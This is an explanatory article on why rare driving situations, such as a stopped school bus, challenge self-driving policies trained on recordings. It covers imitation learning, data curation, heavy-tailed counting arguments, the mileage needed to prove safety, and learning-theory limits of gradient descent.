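# Rare driving situations, the volume of training data, and what data selection leaves out

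## How a car learns to drive from recordings, and why rare situations are a problem

A self-driving car uses data from its cameras and other sensors to steer, brake and accelerate. Engineers used to split that job between separate programs for perception, prediction, planning and control. A growing number of developers now train one large neural network to do most or all of it, mainly on recordings of human driving. Most of that driving is routine, but many of the situations that determine whether a car is safe are rare. Developers and safety specialists disagree about whether more recordings can solve this problem.

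The example throughout is a stopped school bus. When the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation of the robotaxi company Waymo, it described a bus at a standstill with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car should stop and stay stopped until the lights go off and the arm folds back.

### Copying the recorded driver

The policy is the learned function at the centre of such a system. It takes in sensor data and outputs a driving action or a planned path. In his 2025 talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, said that thirty seconds of input from seven or eight cameras can come to about two billion tokens, the small units into which a network divides its data. The network has to reduce these to about two tokens, which represent the next steering and acceleration.

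Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the actions of recorded drivers. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, traces its use in driving to ALVINN, an early network that mapped camera images directly to steering commands. One advantage of the approach is that recorded driving shows human preferences that programmers struggle to write down. Elluswamy gives the example of a puddle on a two-way road. A driver who can see that nothing is coming will swing into the oncoming lane to avoid the puddle, but it is hard to write a rule that weighs the puddle against the oncoming lane correctly. Another advantage is that imitation learning can in theory use data from large fleets of human-driven cars. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) noted this advantage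 but described handling the full range of driving as an unsolved problem.

Behavioural cloning is the simplest way for a car to learn to drive from recordings. In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, Kieto (2026) recorded an expert in a driving simulator 20 times a second, storing each observation with the throttle, brake and steering that the expert applied. Training then adjusts the network to make the average gap between its actions and the expert's as small as possible. The average is taken over the moments the expert encountered, so common moments dominate it. Kieto balanced his 30-second recordings between left turns, right turns and driving straight on, but 89% of the short windows that the network trained on were still straight driving, because a car spends most of a recording approaching a junction and leaving it. Similarly, the second or two in which a driver reacts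 to a school bus's stop arm may be a small part of a recording.

A cloned policy also learns only from examples of driving, not from traffic law. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) describes a robotaxi that wrongly passed a stopped school bus in Austin in January 2026, as did three human-driven vehicles. Training on recordings of those three drivers would have taught the wrong behavior. Even recordings of good drivers are incomplete. At most moments several actions would be safe, but the recording contains only the one the driver chose, as Mobileye's *Why learning from data gets harder in the tail* explains.

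### Tests with and without the policy at the wheel

In an open-loop test, engineers feed the policy a recording and compare the path it predicts with the path the driver took. The policy's output doesn't affect the next frame. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives, in simulation or on the road, and its actions change what happens next.

A policy can match recorded driving closely and still drive badly when it controls the car. If a recording shows a driver waiting forty seconds behind a school bus, a policy could match nearly all of it by predicting that a stationary car stays stationary, without using the stop arm. That shortcut would not help the same policy stop if it were in control at 30 miles an hour, 50 metres short of the bus. Elluswamy warned more generally that a model trained on plenty of driving may look amazing in open loop and still not drive well.

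Closed-loop driving also exposes covariate shift, the mismatch that arises when a policy's own small errors take it into states that its training data did not contain. Competent drivers seldom drift out of position, so recordings of them hold few examples of how to recover. Kieto cites the standard bound on the number of bad decisions, where ε is the policy's error rate per decision on the expert's states and T is the number of decisions. If each error led to only one bad decision, the expected total would be Tε. In the worst case, one error leaves the car in unfamiliar states for the rest of the drive, and the expected total grows with T²ε. At 20 decisions a second, a minute of driving is 1,200 decisions. With an error rate of one in 10,000, the expected total for that minute is 0.12 bad decisions if each error affects only one decision, and roughly 72 in the worst case.

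Real policies do not always come near the worst case. Kieto's policy, trained on about 3.3 hours of simulated driving, drove for hours without a collision in his own runs, though there was no other traffic and the simulator supplied route information. Cloned policies have done worse in harder settings. *From Imitation to Optimization* (2025) reports covariate shift in a cloned policy with a modern Transformer architecture, trained on Waymo's public data. At Waymo, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale found in *ChauffeurNet* (2018) that 30 million examples were "still not enough" for plain cloning to handle complex situations. They got better results by perturbing the examples and penalising bad outcomes such as collisions.

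Covariate shift and rarity both leave a policy without relevant examples, but for different reasons. Covariate shift results from the policy's own driving and can happen even on an empty road. Rare situations, such as a school bus extending its stop arm, arise regardless of how the policy drives.

### What counts as rare

Which situations are rare depends on where a car drives. Every system has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather and other conditions it is designed to work in. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The draft requires manufacturers to describe this domain, including its geographic limits, road types, weather, lighting and other road users, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone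 for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A developer can reduce the number of rare situations its cars must handle by excluding icy roads from the domain, but excluding school buses in an American city is much harder. Widening the domain adds new rare situations. When the robotaxi developer Motional expanded to Santa Monica, its cars began to encounter many pedestrians carrying surfboards, who were missing from its recordings from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, according to its *Mining For Scenarios To Help Better Train Our AVs* (2022).

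A scenario is a class of driving situations that share the features that matter for the right response, such as "school bus stopped with its arm out". The long tail is the very large number of scenarios that are each rare but together make up a notable share of the risk, and an edge case is a single situation from that tail. Koopman compares the tail to a lottery in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. Records of a million Powerball tickets will probably include neither the grand prize nor a million-dollar win, though players care most about those outcomes. Severe crashes are also rare outcomes that matter greatly, and a large set of driving records can miss them in the same way.

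Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, uses "edge case" more broadly than this, to mean anything under-represented in the training data. Heavy parkas count if a fleet recorded only in summer. This broader meaning is useful because it includes things that are common on the street but absent from the data. But Koopman also says that any mistake by a car without an equipment defect is an edge case by definition, which assumes without evidence that missing data caused the mistake.

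The easiest rare situations to picture involve rare objects. Koopman has seen stop signs at naval air stations where traffic waits for jet fighters to cross. His team also found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its makers had not trained it in rain or around construction sites.

A rare combination may consist entirely of common things. Any good training set includes pedestrians, poles and stop signs. If a stop sign's pole is fixed in the ground and a pedestrian is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the person cross, and go. But if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". The school bus is another example, since the bus, the red sign and the children are all common, but the position of one hinged arm reverses what the car should do.

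Rare situations also arise from other people's behaviour. Elluswamy showed a video in which a car ahead spins, hits a barrier and bounces back into the Tesla's lane; the Tesla had begun to brake before the impact. Tech Brew (2026) interviewed an expert, Olson, who considers edge cases that involve human behaviour and require reasoning trickier than unusual sights, which general-purpose vision software handles fairly well.

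These differences affect the search for examples. A detector may flag a strange object in a single frame but miss a strange combination of familiar objects. Strange behaviour may be recognisable only over several seconds.

### From the car to the training set

Suppose a customer driving home comes up behind a school bus just as its stop arm swings out. The recording of that moment has to go through several steps before it can be used to train a driving policy.

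Data selection begins in the car, where software called a *trigger* decides whether to save a recording. *A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection* (2026) describes a design in which the trigger collects the relevant vehicle signals, checks them against a logical condition as new data arrive, and starts or flags a recording when the condition holds. By Elluswamy's account, Tesla also uses small networks to look for particular scenarios, and compares its model's predictions with what then happened. The car industry used to record large volumes of data first and evaluate them later, and *From Big Data to Fast Data* (2026) traces a move towards selection inside the vehicle.

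After the *upload*, engineers synchronise the sensor streams, clean them and cut them into clips, the short stretches of driving used as units of training data. *DriveFoundry* (2026) describes a production line of this kind. *Filtering* discards faulty or unhelpful clips, but it can also discard useful moments. Kieto's filter, for example, dropped windows without a clear direction of travel and also removed some entries into turns. *Removal of near-duplicates* thins out clips that closely resemble others. Companies do this because redundant examples cost money to label and, according to Scale AI's *Taming long tail*, "yield little marginal improvement".

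*Labelling* marks the objects, lanes, signal states and the paths of other road users in the remaining data. Software produces many of these labels, and people review some of them. Motional's system turned such labels into hundreds of searchable attributes, so an engineer could ask for every clip in which another car cut in.

*Weighting* decides how much each clip counts in training. Reweighting means making some examples count more, or appear more often, than they do in the recordings. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for this sort of choice that adds up three quantities: how dangerous the scenario is, how uncertain the current model is about it, and how far it lies from the data already in the training set. Developers would set the relative importance of the three. The score falls as the model gets better at a scenario,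 so they have to keep recalculating it.

Curation includes every step that decides which recordings enter the training set and how much weight they get. A scenario's retention rate is the share of its recorded examples that remain after curation. If a fleet records 400 stops behind school buses and 60 reach training, the rate is 15%. The support of the training data is the set of situations that have some chance of appearing in it. A scenario with a retention rate of zero is outside the support, no matter how often the fleet recorded it.

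Developers run this process as a loop, which *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) calls a data flywheel. The system flags errors from cars in use, annotators relabel those cases, and engineers retrain the model and send it out again.

### Four questions in one

When a robotaxi drives past a stopped school bus, deciding whether it needed more data means answering four separate questions, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

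1. Did any car record the situation? A car in the fleet has to meet the bus, and the trigger has to fire. This depends on miles, places, seasons and school hours.
2. Did curation keep it? The answer lies in retention rates by scenario, which the size of the fleet does not reveal.
3. Did the policy learn it? A clip can sit in the training set and still have too little influence on the result, or the network may pick up the wrong cue from it.
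4. Can anyone show that the policy learned it? That takes a test with enough stopped school buses in it, preferably in closed loop.

An overall test score can hide failures in rare situations. If one test clip in 100,000 shows a stopped school bus, a policy that fails every such clip loses only a thousandth of a percentage point on its overall score. Elluswamy observes that a random sample from a fleet is mostly boring highway driving, and calls building a balanced test set "extremely important but very tedious work".

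A car can fail at a school bus even if no recording was missing from its training data. Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 because cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again while the bus's stop arm was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which carries Waymo's own account, traces the behaviour to a software change that affected how the system predicted other road users' actions.

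The wider dispute is about how much a large volume of data can achieve. One side holds that a large enough fleet will eventually meet nearly everything, and that a network trained on those encounters will cope with the rest. The other side agrees that volume is needed but denies that it is enough. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) takes the second view, which is unsurprising because the company sells tools and systems built around it. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), also from Mobileye, argues that adding data, model size and computation helps, but too slowly where rare, safety-critical scenarios demand very low error. Koopman goes further, arguing that there are for practical purposes infinitely many edge cases and that retraining on a known one may not work. Part of the disagreement is over whether "data alone" means raw volume or data that someone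 has carefully selected. Few developers argue that raw volume is enough. Tesla, which has one of the largest fleets, does not train on everything its cars could supply. Elluswamy spoke of refining 500 years of driving, more than the company could ever store, down to an "essential amount".

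## Counting arguments: how much driving it takes to meet rare events

The case for training on a large volume of data starts with how often a large fleet meets rare situations. If a situation comes up once in 10 million miles, a fleet that drives 10 billion miles should meet it about 1,000 times. Most people drive less than a million miles in their lives and will never see it.

If an event happens at a rate of p per mile, a fleet that drives N miles will meet it Np times on average. If the encounters are independent, the chance of never meeting the event is exp(−Np). That chance is 37% when Np is 1, 5% when Np is 3, and about 1 in 22,000 when Np is 10.

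Fleets differ widely in how far they have driven. Tesla says its robotaxis have covered 10 million miles, though Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the figure may include supervised driving. Fraga's *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars had passed 300 million miles by late October 2026. Asianet Newsable's *Alphabet's Waymo Breaches Fresh Milestone* reports that Tesla's customers had driven over 8 billion miles by early 2026 with its Full Self-Driving software, which a person has to supervise.

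| Fleet | Miles | Event once in 10 million miles | Event once in a billion miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla robotaxis | 10 million | 1 expected; 37% chance of none | 0.01 expected; 99% chance of none |
| Waymo, driverless | 300 million | 30 expected; negligible chance of none | 0.3 expected; 74% chance of none |
| Tesla customers, supervised | 8 billion | 800 expected; negligible chance of none | 8 expected; 0.03% chance of none |

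By these numbers, a large customer fleet has an advantage. An event that Waymo's cars have probably never encountered may already have happened to Tesla's customers several times.

The table counts encounters, whether or not they produced useful recordings. According to Visconti's *Very little of Tesla FSD distance driven is actually useful for training*, Elon Musk said in 2024 that only about one mile in 10,000 was useful for training Tesla's network. At that rate, 8 billion miles would contain 800,000 useful ones. The same ratio shouldn't be applied to the 800 encounters in the table, since the useless miles are presumably the routine ones. But the encounters only help if Tesla's selection process recognises them.

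### Why a whole tail is harder than one event

For a single event with probability p per mile, each additional 2.3/p miles of driving cuts the chance of having missed it tenfold. If the event happens once in 10 million miles on average, that is 23 million miles. But a developer has to worry about thousands of rare scenarios, and some will always be too rare for the fleet to have met yet.

Suppose we rank scenarios from the most common to the least, and the frequency of the scenario at rank r is C·r^(−b), where C is a constant. The exponent b has to be greater than 1 for the frequencies to add up to a finite total. The closer b is to 1, the heavier the tail. The probability that remains unseen after n samples follows in four steps:

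1. After n samples, the fleet has met the scenario at rank r about n·C·r^(−b) times. It has probably met the scenarios for which this number is above 1 and missed those for which it is well below 1.
2. The boundary lies where n·C·r^(−b) = 1, which is at rank R = (Cn)^(1/b).
3. The combined probability of all the scenarios beyond R is roughly C·R^(−(b−1))/(b−1).
4. Substituting for R shows that this unseen probability shrinks in proportion to n^(−(b−1)/b).

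The sharp boundary is a simplification, but a full calculation changes only the constant in front.

| Exponent b | Unseen probability shrinks as | Data needed to cut it tenfold | Cut from doubling the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | n^(−2/3) | 32 times as much | 37% |
| 2 | n^(−1/2) | 100 times as much | 29% |
| 1.5 | n^(−1/3) | 1,000 times as much | 21% |
| 1.25 | n^(−1/5) | 100,000 times as much | 13% |

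A hundred times Waymo's mileage would be 30 billion miles. The company adds about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), so at that pace it would need about 150 years. A hundred thousand times its mileage would be 30 trillion miles, or about ten years of driving by everyone in the United States, who together drive over 3 trillion miles a year according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*.

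### Koopman's two worlds

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) made a similar argument without algebra. He imagined two worlds in which a self-driving car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average. In both, its developers test it for a billion miles and fix whatever goes wrong.

In the easy world there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. The developers see each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. In the hard world there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. The developers again see about 1,000 surprises, but nearly all of them are different, and they cover only 1% of the kinds. After the developers fix every kind they saw, the car goes 1.01 million miles between surprises instead of 1 million.

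In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman concluded that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety through a "simplistic drive/fail/fix development process". He wanted cars that could cope with new situations and detect when they were facing a surprise.

His numbers are a stronger argument against relying on test fleets than against relying on very large customer fleets. In the hard world, 8 billion miles of driving would include about 8% of the kinds of surprise, and 100 billion miles about 63%. All US driving in a single year would include each kind about 30 times. Someone who could record a large share of ordinary traffic would therefore make progress even in the hard world, if they could pick out the right moments from trillions of miles.

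### Estimating what a fleet has not met

The rate of surprises is the same in both of Koopman's worlds, so developers can't use it to tell which one they are in. But they can look at how often surprises repeat. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The Good-Turing method estimates the probability that the next sample will be of a new type by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of samples.

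In the hard world, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be one-offs, giving an estimate of 99%, while the easy world would have almost no one-offs and an estimate close to zero. The method works because a type with probability p has a chance of about np·exp(−np) of appearing exactly once in n samples. Summing this over all types and dividing by n gives the sum of p·exp(−np), which is also the expected total probability of the types that have not appeared.

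A developer could apply this to its own recordings. If it sorted 100,000 unusual clips into types and 2,000 types had only one clip each, it would estimate a 2% chance that the next unusual clip would be a new type. Repeating this estimate as the fleet grew would show how fast that chance was falling, and so give a rough value for b.

The estimate depends on how finely the engineers divide situations into types. "School bus stopped with its arm out" could be one type, or dozens if they separate it by weather, light and road layout, and the finer division will produce more one-offs. The estimate also covers only what the cars record, so a scenario that fires no trigger won't appear even as a one-off. It counts a new type of roadside advertisement as much as a new way for a child to run into the road, so a low probability of meeting an unseen type doesn't guarantee that the unseen types pose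 little risk.

### Is driving really like this?

There seems to be no public measurement of b for driving. Mobileye lists heavy-tailed scenarios among the properties of driving when it applies its theoretical model to self-driving cars. Koopman is more tentative. His 2018 slide on the subject has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", and in 2026 he wrote only that the distribution "might be" too heavy for developers to catch enough rare events. The value of b matters because the same tenfold improvement takes 1,000 times as much data at b = 1.25 as at b = 2. Without a measurement, the argument shows only that relying on data volume could fail badly.

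The calculations also treat miles as independent samples, which they are not. Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* describes how hundreds of Waymo's cars stalled across San Francisco during a power cut one December. The cars may have made hundreds of recordings, but all of the same power cut. Suppose that cars meet some event once in 10 million miles on average, but always in clusters of 100 encounters. In 300 million miles, a fleet should still expect 30 encounters, but only 0.3 separate clusters. The chance that it meets none is then 74%, compared with almost zero if the encounters were independent.

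Clustering also affects safety directly. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) discusses a developer who watches for near misses and fixes each problem before a similar one causes a crash. The developer could argue that the unhandled edge cases are unlikely to cause harm, but would have to address the possibility that one cause triggers many of them at once.

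Location is another source of dependence. The 271.3 million driverless miles that Waymo counts up to June 2026 all come from five metropolitan areas, and nearly two-thirds come from Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Another 100 million miles in Phoenix would add very little data on snow. Timing matters too. Koopman's list of situations that need local knowledge includes Halloween, foot races and the chaos around schools on the first day of term, which a whole summer of driving could fail to capture.

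Finally, the derivation assumes a fixed list of scenarios, but new ones keep appearing as road layouts, vehicles and habits change, and some old recordings no longer represent current driving. If new scenarios keep appearing, the unseen probability levels off instead of falling towards zero, at a level that depends on how quickly the fleet finds them. Expanding where the fleet drives has the same effect. Waymo suspended all its freeway trips in November 2026, about a year after opening them to customers, after incidents that included three cars driving into a closed construction zone, according to dpa-AFX's *Waymo stoppt autonome Fahrten auf US-Autobahnen* (2026).

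### Scenarios made of familiar parts

The arithmetic so far treats each scenario separately, as though experience of one did not help a car handle another. This is probably too pessimistic, because scenarios share parts, and a car may have already encountered some parts of a scenario that is new to it.

If a scenario consists of a road type, a weather condition, another road user and that road user's action, with ten equally common options for each, these 40 parts can form 10,000 combinations. A random set of 100 clips would almost certainly contain all 40 parts but at most 1% of the combinations. If a policy can learn the parts and combine them correctly, it needs far less data than the counting argument implies.

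Koopman's example of a construction worker with a stop sign shows the limit of this, because the correct response there depends on the combination. He adds that a car should stay stopped for a crossing guard who holds out a stop paddle but disregard the paddle when it hangs loosely at the guard's side. A stop sign on a student's backpack isn't a traffic sign. A policy that responded to "stop sign near a school" would sometimes be wrong.

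He also gives an example from his own driving. He saw a person beside the road and a dog in the middle of it, and might have driven between them, but he slowed down because something looked odd. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash that he couldn't see. He didn't need to have seen this scenario before, only to notice that he didn't understand it and slow down.

Both points hold, but for different scenarios. A school bus in an unusual colour calls for the same response as any other school bus, so counting it as a new scenario exaggerates the problem. The position of the stop arm does change the response, so a policy needs to have learned that distinction. Safety therefore depends on the number of distinctions that change the correct response, which may be much smaller than the number of scenarios. Nobody seems to have counted these distinctions either. A policy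 may also fail to learn a distinction that is in the recordings, for reasons that learning theory studies.

Koopman says the relevant question is whether developers can catch enough edge cases, not necessarily all of them, for people to accept the remaining risk. He thinks reaching that point is "easily a decade away", if it is possible.

### Meeting an event and proving safety

A developer can train on the rare events its cars meet, but to prove that a car is safe, the developer needs a long enough record of the car driving itself without too many failures. Tesla's 8 billion supervised miles help much more with training than with proving safety, because a supervising driver may have prevented failures that the developer would need to count.

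In the simplest case, where n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bound is the rate p at which a perfect record would still have a 5% chance, so it solves (1−p)^n = 0.05. For small p, the solution is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

The best-known application to self-driving cars is Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. It starts from the 2013 US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. Dividing 3 by the death rate gives the same answer.

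They considered this a lower bound, because no real fleet would be perfect. So they also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to measure its rate to within 20%, and how far it would have to drive to show that it was better than human drivers if it really was 20% better. For the second calculation, they required an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
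|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million |

At the time, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had 55 vehicles and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to reach 275 million miles and about 500 years to reach 11 billion. They concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting cars on sale.

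### What 300 million driverless miles can show

Ten years later, Waymo has passed the lowest of those thresholds for deaths, 275 million miles, but the proof requires those miles to be free of deaths. A news article, *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. The Waymo car may have done nothing wrong, but the human benchmark includes every road death regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one. The same method requires about 435 million miles with one death and about 580 million with two.

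At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would need more than 50 years to reach 11 billion miles. But the 11 billion figure assumes a car only 20% safer than human drivers, and a bigger difference is easier to detect. If the true death rate were half the human rate, Kalra and Paddock's formula would give about 1.1 billion miles, which Waymo could reach in around four years. The formula is only approximate there, because only about six deaths would be expected over that distance. Clubic reports that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

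Injuries are much more common than deaths, and 300 million miles is well beyond all three injury thresholds in the table. Waymo can therefore compare its injury crashes statistically with those of human drivers, as it does in its published safety data. Tesla's robotaxis have driven far too few miles for such a comparison on deaths. Even if all 10 million of their miles were driverless and free of deaths, the rule of three would show only that their death rate was below 30 per 100 million miles, about 28 times the human rate.

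A mileage total also combines miles driven by different software versions in different places. The formulas assume a constant failure rate, but developers keep changing the software, and a change can introduce a fault, as in Waymo's school bus recall. The benchmark also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock note that US road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

A good overall record is also weak evidence about any particular rare scenario. If a scenario comes up once in 10 million miles, 300 million miles should contain about 30 encounters. Handling all 30 correctly would show only that the car fails in less than about 10% of these encounters. Lowering that bound to 1% would take 300 encounters without a failure, or about 3 billion miles of driving. Developers can reach that number sooner by staging the scenario on a test track or in simulation, but, as Koopman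 points out in his slides, that "only tests things you have thought of".

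## Learning theory: why a recorded event may still not be learned

Counting arguments give an estimate of how often a fleet will meet a rare event. But recording an encounter with a school bus doesn't help unless training on it changes the network. In Mobileye's May 2026 essay *Why learning from data gets harder in the tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that the usual training method makes this change much harder to achieve for rare events than for common ones.

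The usual training method is stochastic gradient descent. A network has millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a loss function measures how far its output is from what the recorded driver did. At each step, the training software picks one example or a small batch at random. It calculates how the loss on those examples changes with each parameter (the gradient) and moves the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the move. Each step changes parameters that the network also needs for other situations, so a step based on a clip of motorway driving can undo a little of what the network learned from a clip of a school bus.

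### Signal and noise

The argument assumes that driving is heavy-tailed, so that the r-th most common scenario occurs with a frequency proportional to r^(−b). It also assumes that a recording shows only one of several correct actions. On an empty road with two lanes in each direction, for example, a driver may use either lane. If half of drivers choose each, a network that gives both a 50% probability is already as good as it can be, but every new clip shows one choice and pushes the parameters towards it. These pushes cancel out on average but not at any single step. Finally, the argument assumes plain stochastic gradient descent, which uses the same learning rate for every parameter.

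The essay works out the consequences in an artificial classification problem. In this problem, 90% of inputs are of one common kind, and a coin toss decides the label of each. The other 10% are a large number of rare inputs, each with its own probability p and a single correct label. A network with one hidden layer, meaning one layer of artificial neurons between input and output, has to learn them all. The time it needs for a rare input follows in four steps:

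1. Over T training steps, the rare input comes up about pT times. Its label never varies, so it pushes the relevant part of the network in the same direction each time. The signal therefore grows as pT.
2. The common inputs push at random. Random pushes partly cancel, so their total grows only as √T, like the distance someone covers by stepping left or right at the toss of a coin.
3. The inputs have d dimensions, and the random pushes spread over all of them. Only about 1/√d of each push falls in the direction that matters for the rare input, which makes the noise about √(T/d).
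4. Dividing the signal by the noise gives p√(Td). The network can learn the rare input reliably only when this is at least about 1, so T must reach about 1/(dp²).

The amount of driving needed to learn a scenario grows with the square of its rarity. If one scenario is ten times rarer than another, a fleet needs ten times as much driving to encounter it once, but a hundred times as much to learn it.

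To extend this result from one scenario to the whole tail, let ε be the combined probability of all scenarios beyond rank R. As in the counting argument, ε is proportional to R^(−(b−1)), so the probability p at rank R is proportional to ε^(b/(b−1)). Substituting this into T = 1/(dp²) and solving for ε shows that the probability of meeting an unlearned scenario falls as T^(−(b−1)/(2b)).

This exponent is half of (b−1)/b, the exponent from the counting argument, which needed only one encounter with each case. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, derived the larger exponent for a learner that stores every labelled example and recalls it when the same case recurs.

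| Exponent b | Error exponent with Mobileye's noise | Data needed to cut error tenfold | Data needed if one encounter is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 1,000 times as much | 32 times as much |
| 2 | 0.25 | 10,000 times as much | 100 times as much |
| 1.5 | 0.17 | 1 million times as much | 1,000 times as much |
| 1.25 | 0.1 | 10 billion times as much | 100,000 times as much |

### When noise is the obstacle

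The noise requirement matters only if it exceeds 1/p, the average number of examples needed to see the event once. This happens when p is smaller than 1/d.

It takes about a million examples to encounter an event once if it makes up one example in a million. If d is 1,000, the formula requires a billion examples, which would include about 1,000 encounters. If d is 1,000,000, the formula requires only a million examples, so the noise doesn't increase the number needed beyond what it takes to encounter the event once.

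By the same formula, if d is 1,000, a network trained on a billion examples would still have failed to learn all scenarios rarer than one in a million, including some that the fleet had recorded hundreds of times. If d is 1,000,000, the threshold would be about one in 32 million, and no unlearned scenario would have more than about 30 recordings.

In the essay, d is the number of input dimensions. It isn't clear what value would describe a real driving network. Even a small camera image has tens of thousands of pixels, but neighbouring pixels are so similar that the training noise probably spreads over far fewer independent directions.

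The derivation also does not work out how long noise can build up during training. Mobileye's appendix describes ideal parameter values at which the neurons that handle rare inputs stay off when a common input arrives. Gradient descent does not adjust the incoming connections of a neuron that is off, so common inputs can add noise to those connections only until the network reaches these values. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe the result in *Driving The Long Tail* as rigorously proved. The appendix shows that suitable parameters exist, but its account of training rests on estimates. They present their suggestion that noise compounds in deeper networks as a conjecture.

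They also overstate the result by attributing slow learning to "fundamental information-theoretic limits". In their own example, each rare input has one correct label, so a single encounter contains all the information a learner needs, and Hutter's lookup table would label that input correctly from then on. The limit comes from the training method, which developers can change.

### The curse of rarity

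Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, reached a similar result with a different argument. They considered how accurately a set of examples can estimate the gradient when only rare, safety-critical examples contribute to its expected value. They assumed that gradients from normal driving are individually as large as those from critical moments but average to zero. In that case, ignoring the normal examples leaves the expected gradient unchanged and reduces the variance of the estimate by a factor of at least 1/p, where p is the fraction of examples that are critical. If one example in a million is critical, the variance falls at least a millionfold.

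Under these assumptions, the average gradient is proportional to p, and the random error in estimating it from n examples is proportional to 1/√n, so n must again reach about 1/p² before the gradient exceeds the error. If training ignores the normal examples, the random error shrinks to about √(p/n), and n has to reach only 1/p.

Liu and Feng say that the variance grows exponentially with rarity, but they define rarity as the logarithm of 1/p, so the variance grows only in proportion to 1/p. They also say that it is "not essential" whether the distribution has a long tail. This is compatible with Mobileye's argument, because b does not appear in the requirement for a single scenario and matters only when adding up the whole tail.

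The assumption about normal driving is more realistic for a policy that has already mastered routine driving than for one still learning it. The test Liu and Feng cite comes from their own safety-testing work, where they trained simulated vehicles to behave dangerously around a self-driving car. Restricting the training to critical moments greatly reduced the variance. This result is encouraging, but a driving policy also has to learn ordinary driving.

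Someone also has to identify the critical moments. In a preprint of *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), Liu and Feng warned that collecting crashes is not enough, because the network also needs near misses, in which the car avoided a crash, to learn from success as well as failure. Much of a crash recording may also be useless, because nothing dangerous happens until another driver makes a bad move.

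### Changing the training method

Developers of large language models generally use the adaptive optimiser Adam instead of plain stochastic gradient descent. Adam scales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, compared the two methods by training a small language model on Wikipedia text. The model made little or no progress on rare words with plain stochastic gradient descent, but improved on words of every frequency with Adam.

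They found the same pattern with images. They added roughly 10,000 new classes, with only five images each, to a standard set of handwritten digits that had about 5,000 images of each digit. The new classes made up half the data, but plain gradient descent learned almost nothing about them, while Adam made progress on both the digits and the new classes.

These experiments support Mobileye's claim that plain gradient descent neglects rare cases, but they point to a different cause. The problem remained when Kunstner and colleagues used the full dataset at every step, which removes sampling noise. They explain that a rare class produces a gradient proportional to its frequency, so the network learns it slowly. Raising the learning rate doesn't solve this, because it would make training unstable on the common classes. Adam largely cancels the effect of frequency. However, the experiments measured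 how well the networks fitted their training data, so they don't show that Adam would do better on new examples of a rare class.

Adam may also help less where b is above 1, the range Mobileye's formula covers. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) studied a simple model that predicts the next word from the current one, using sign descent as a simplified stand-in for Adam. Sign descent needed far fewer steps than gradient descent when word frequencies fell as 1/r, but it scaled worse when they fell faster. With b above 1, the error under gradient descent fell with the number of steps at an exponent of (b−1)/b, twice Mobileye's exponent, even though a word in this model can have many correct successors. The calculation used the full dataset at each step, so it had no sampling noise.

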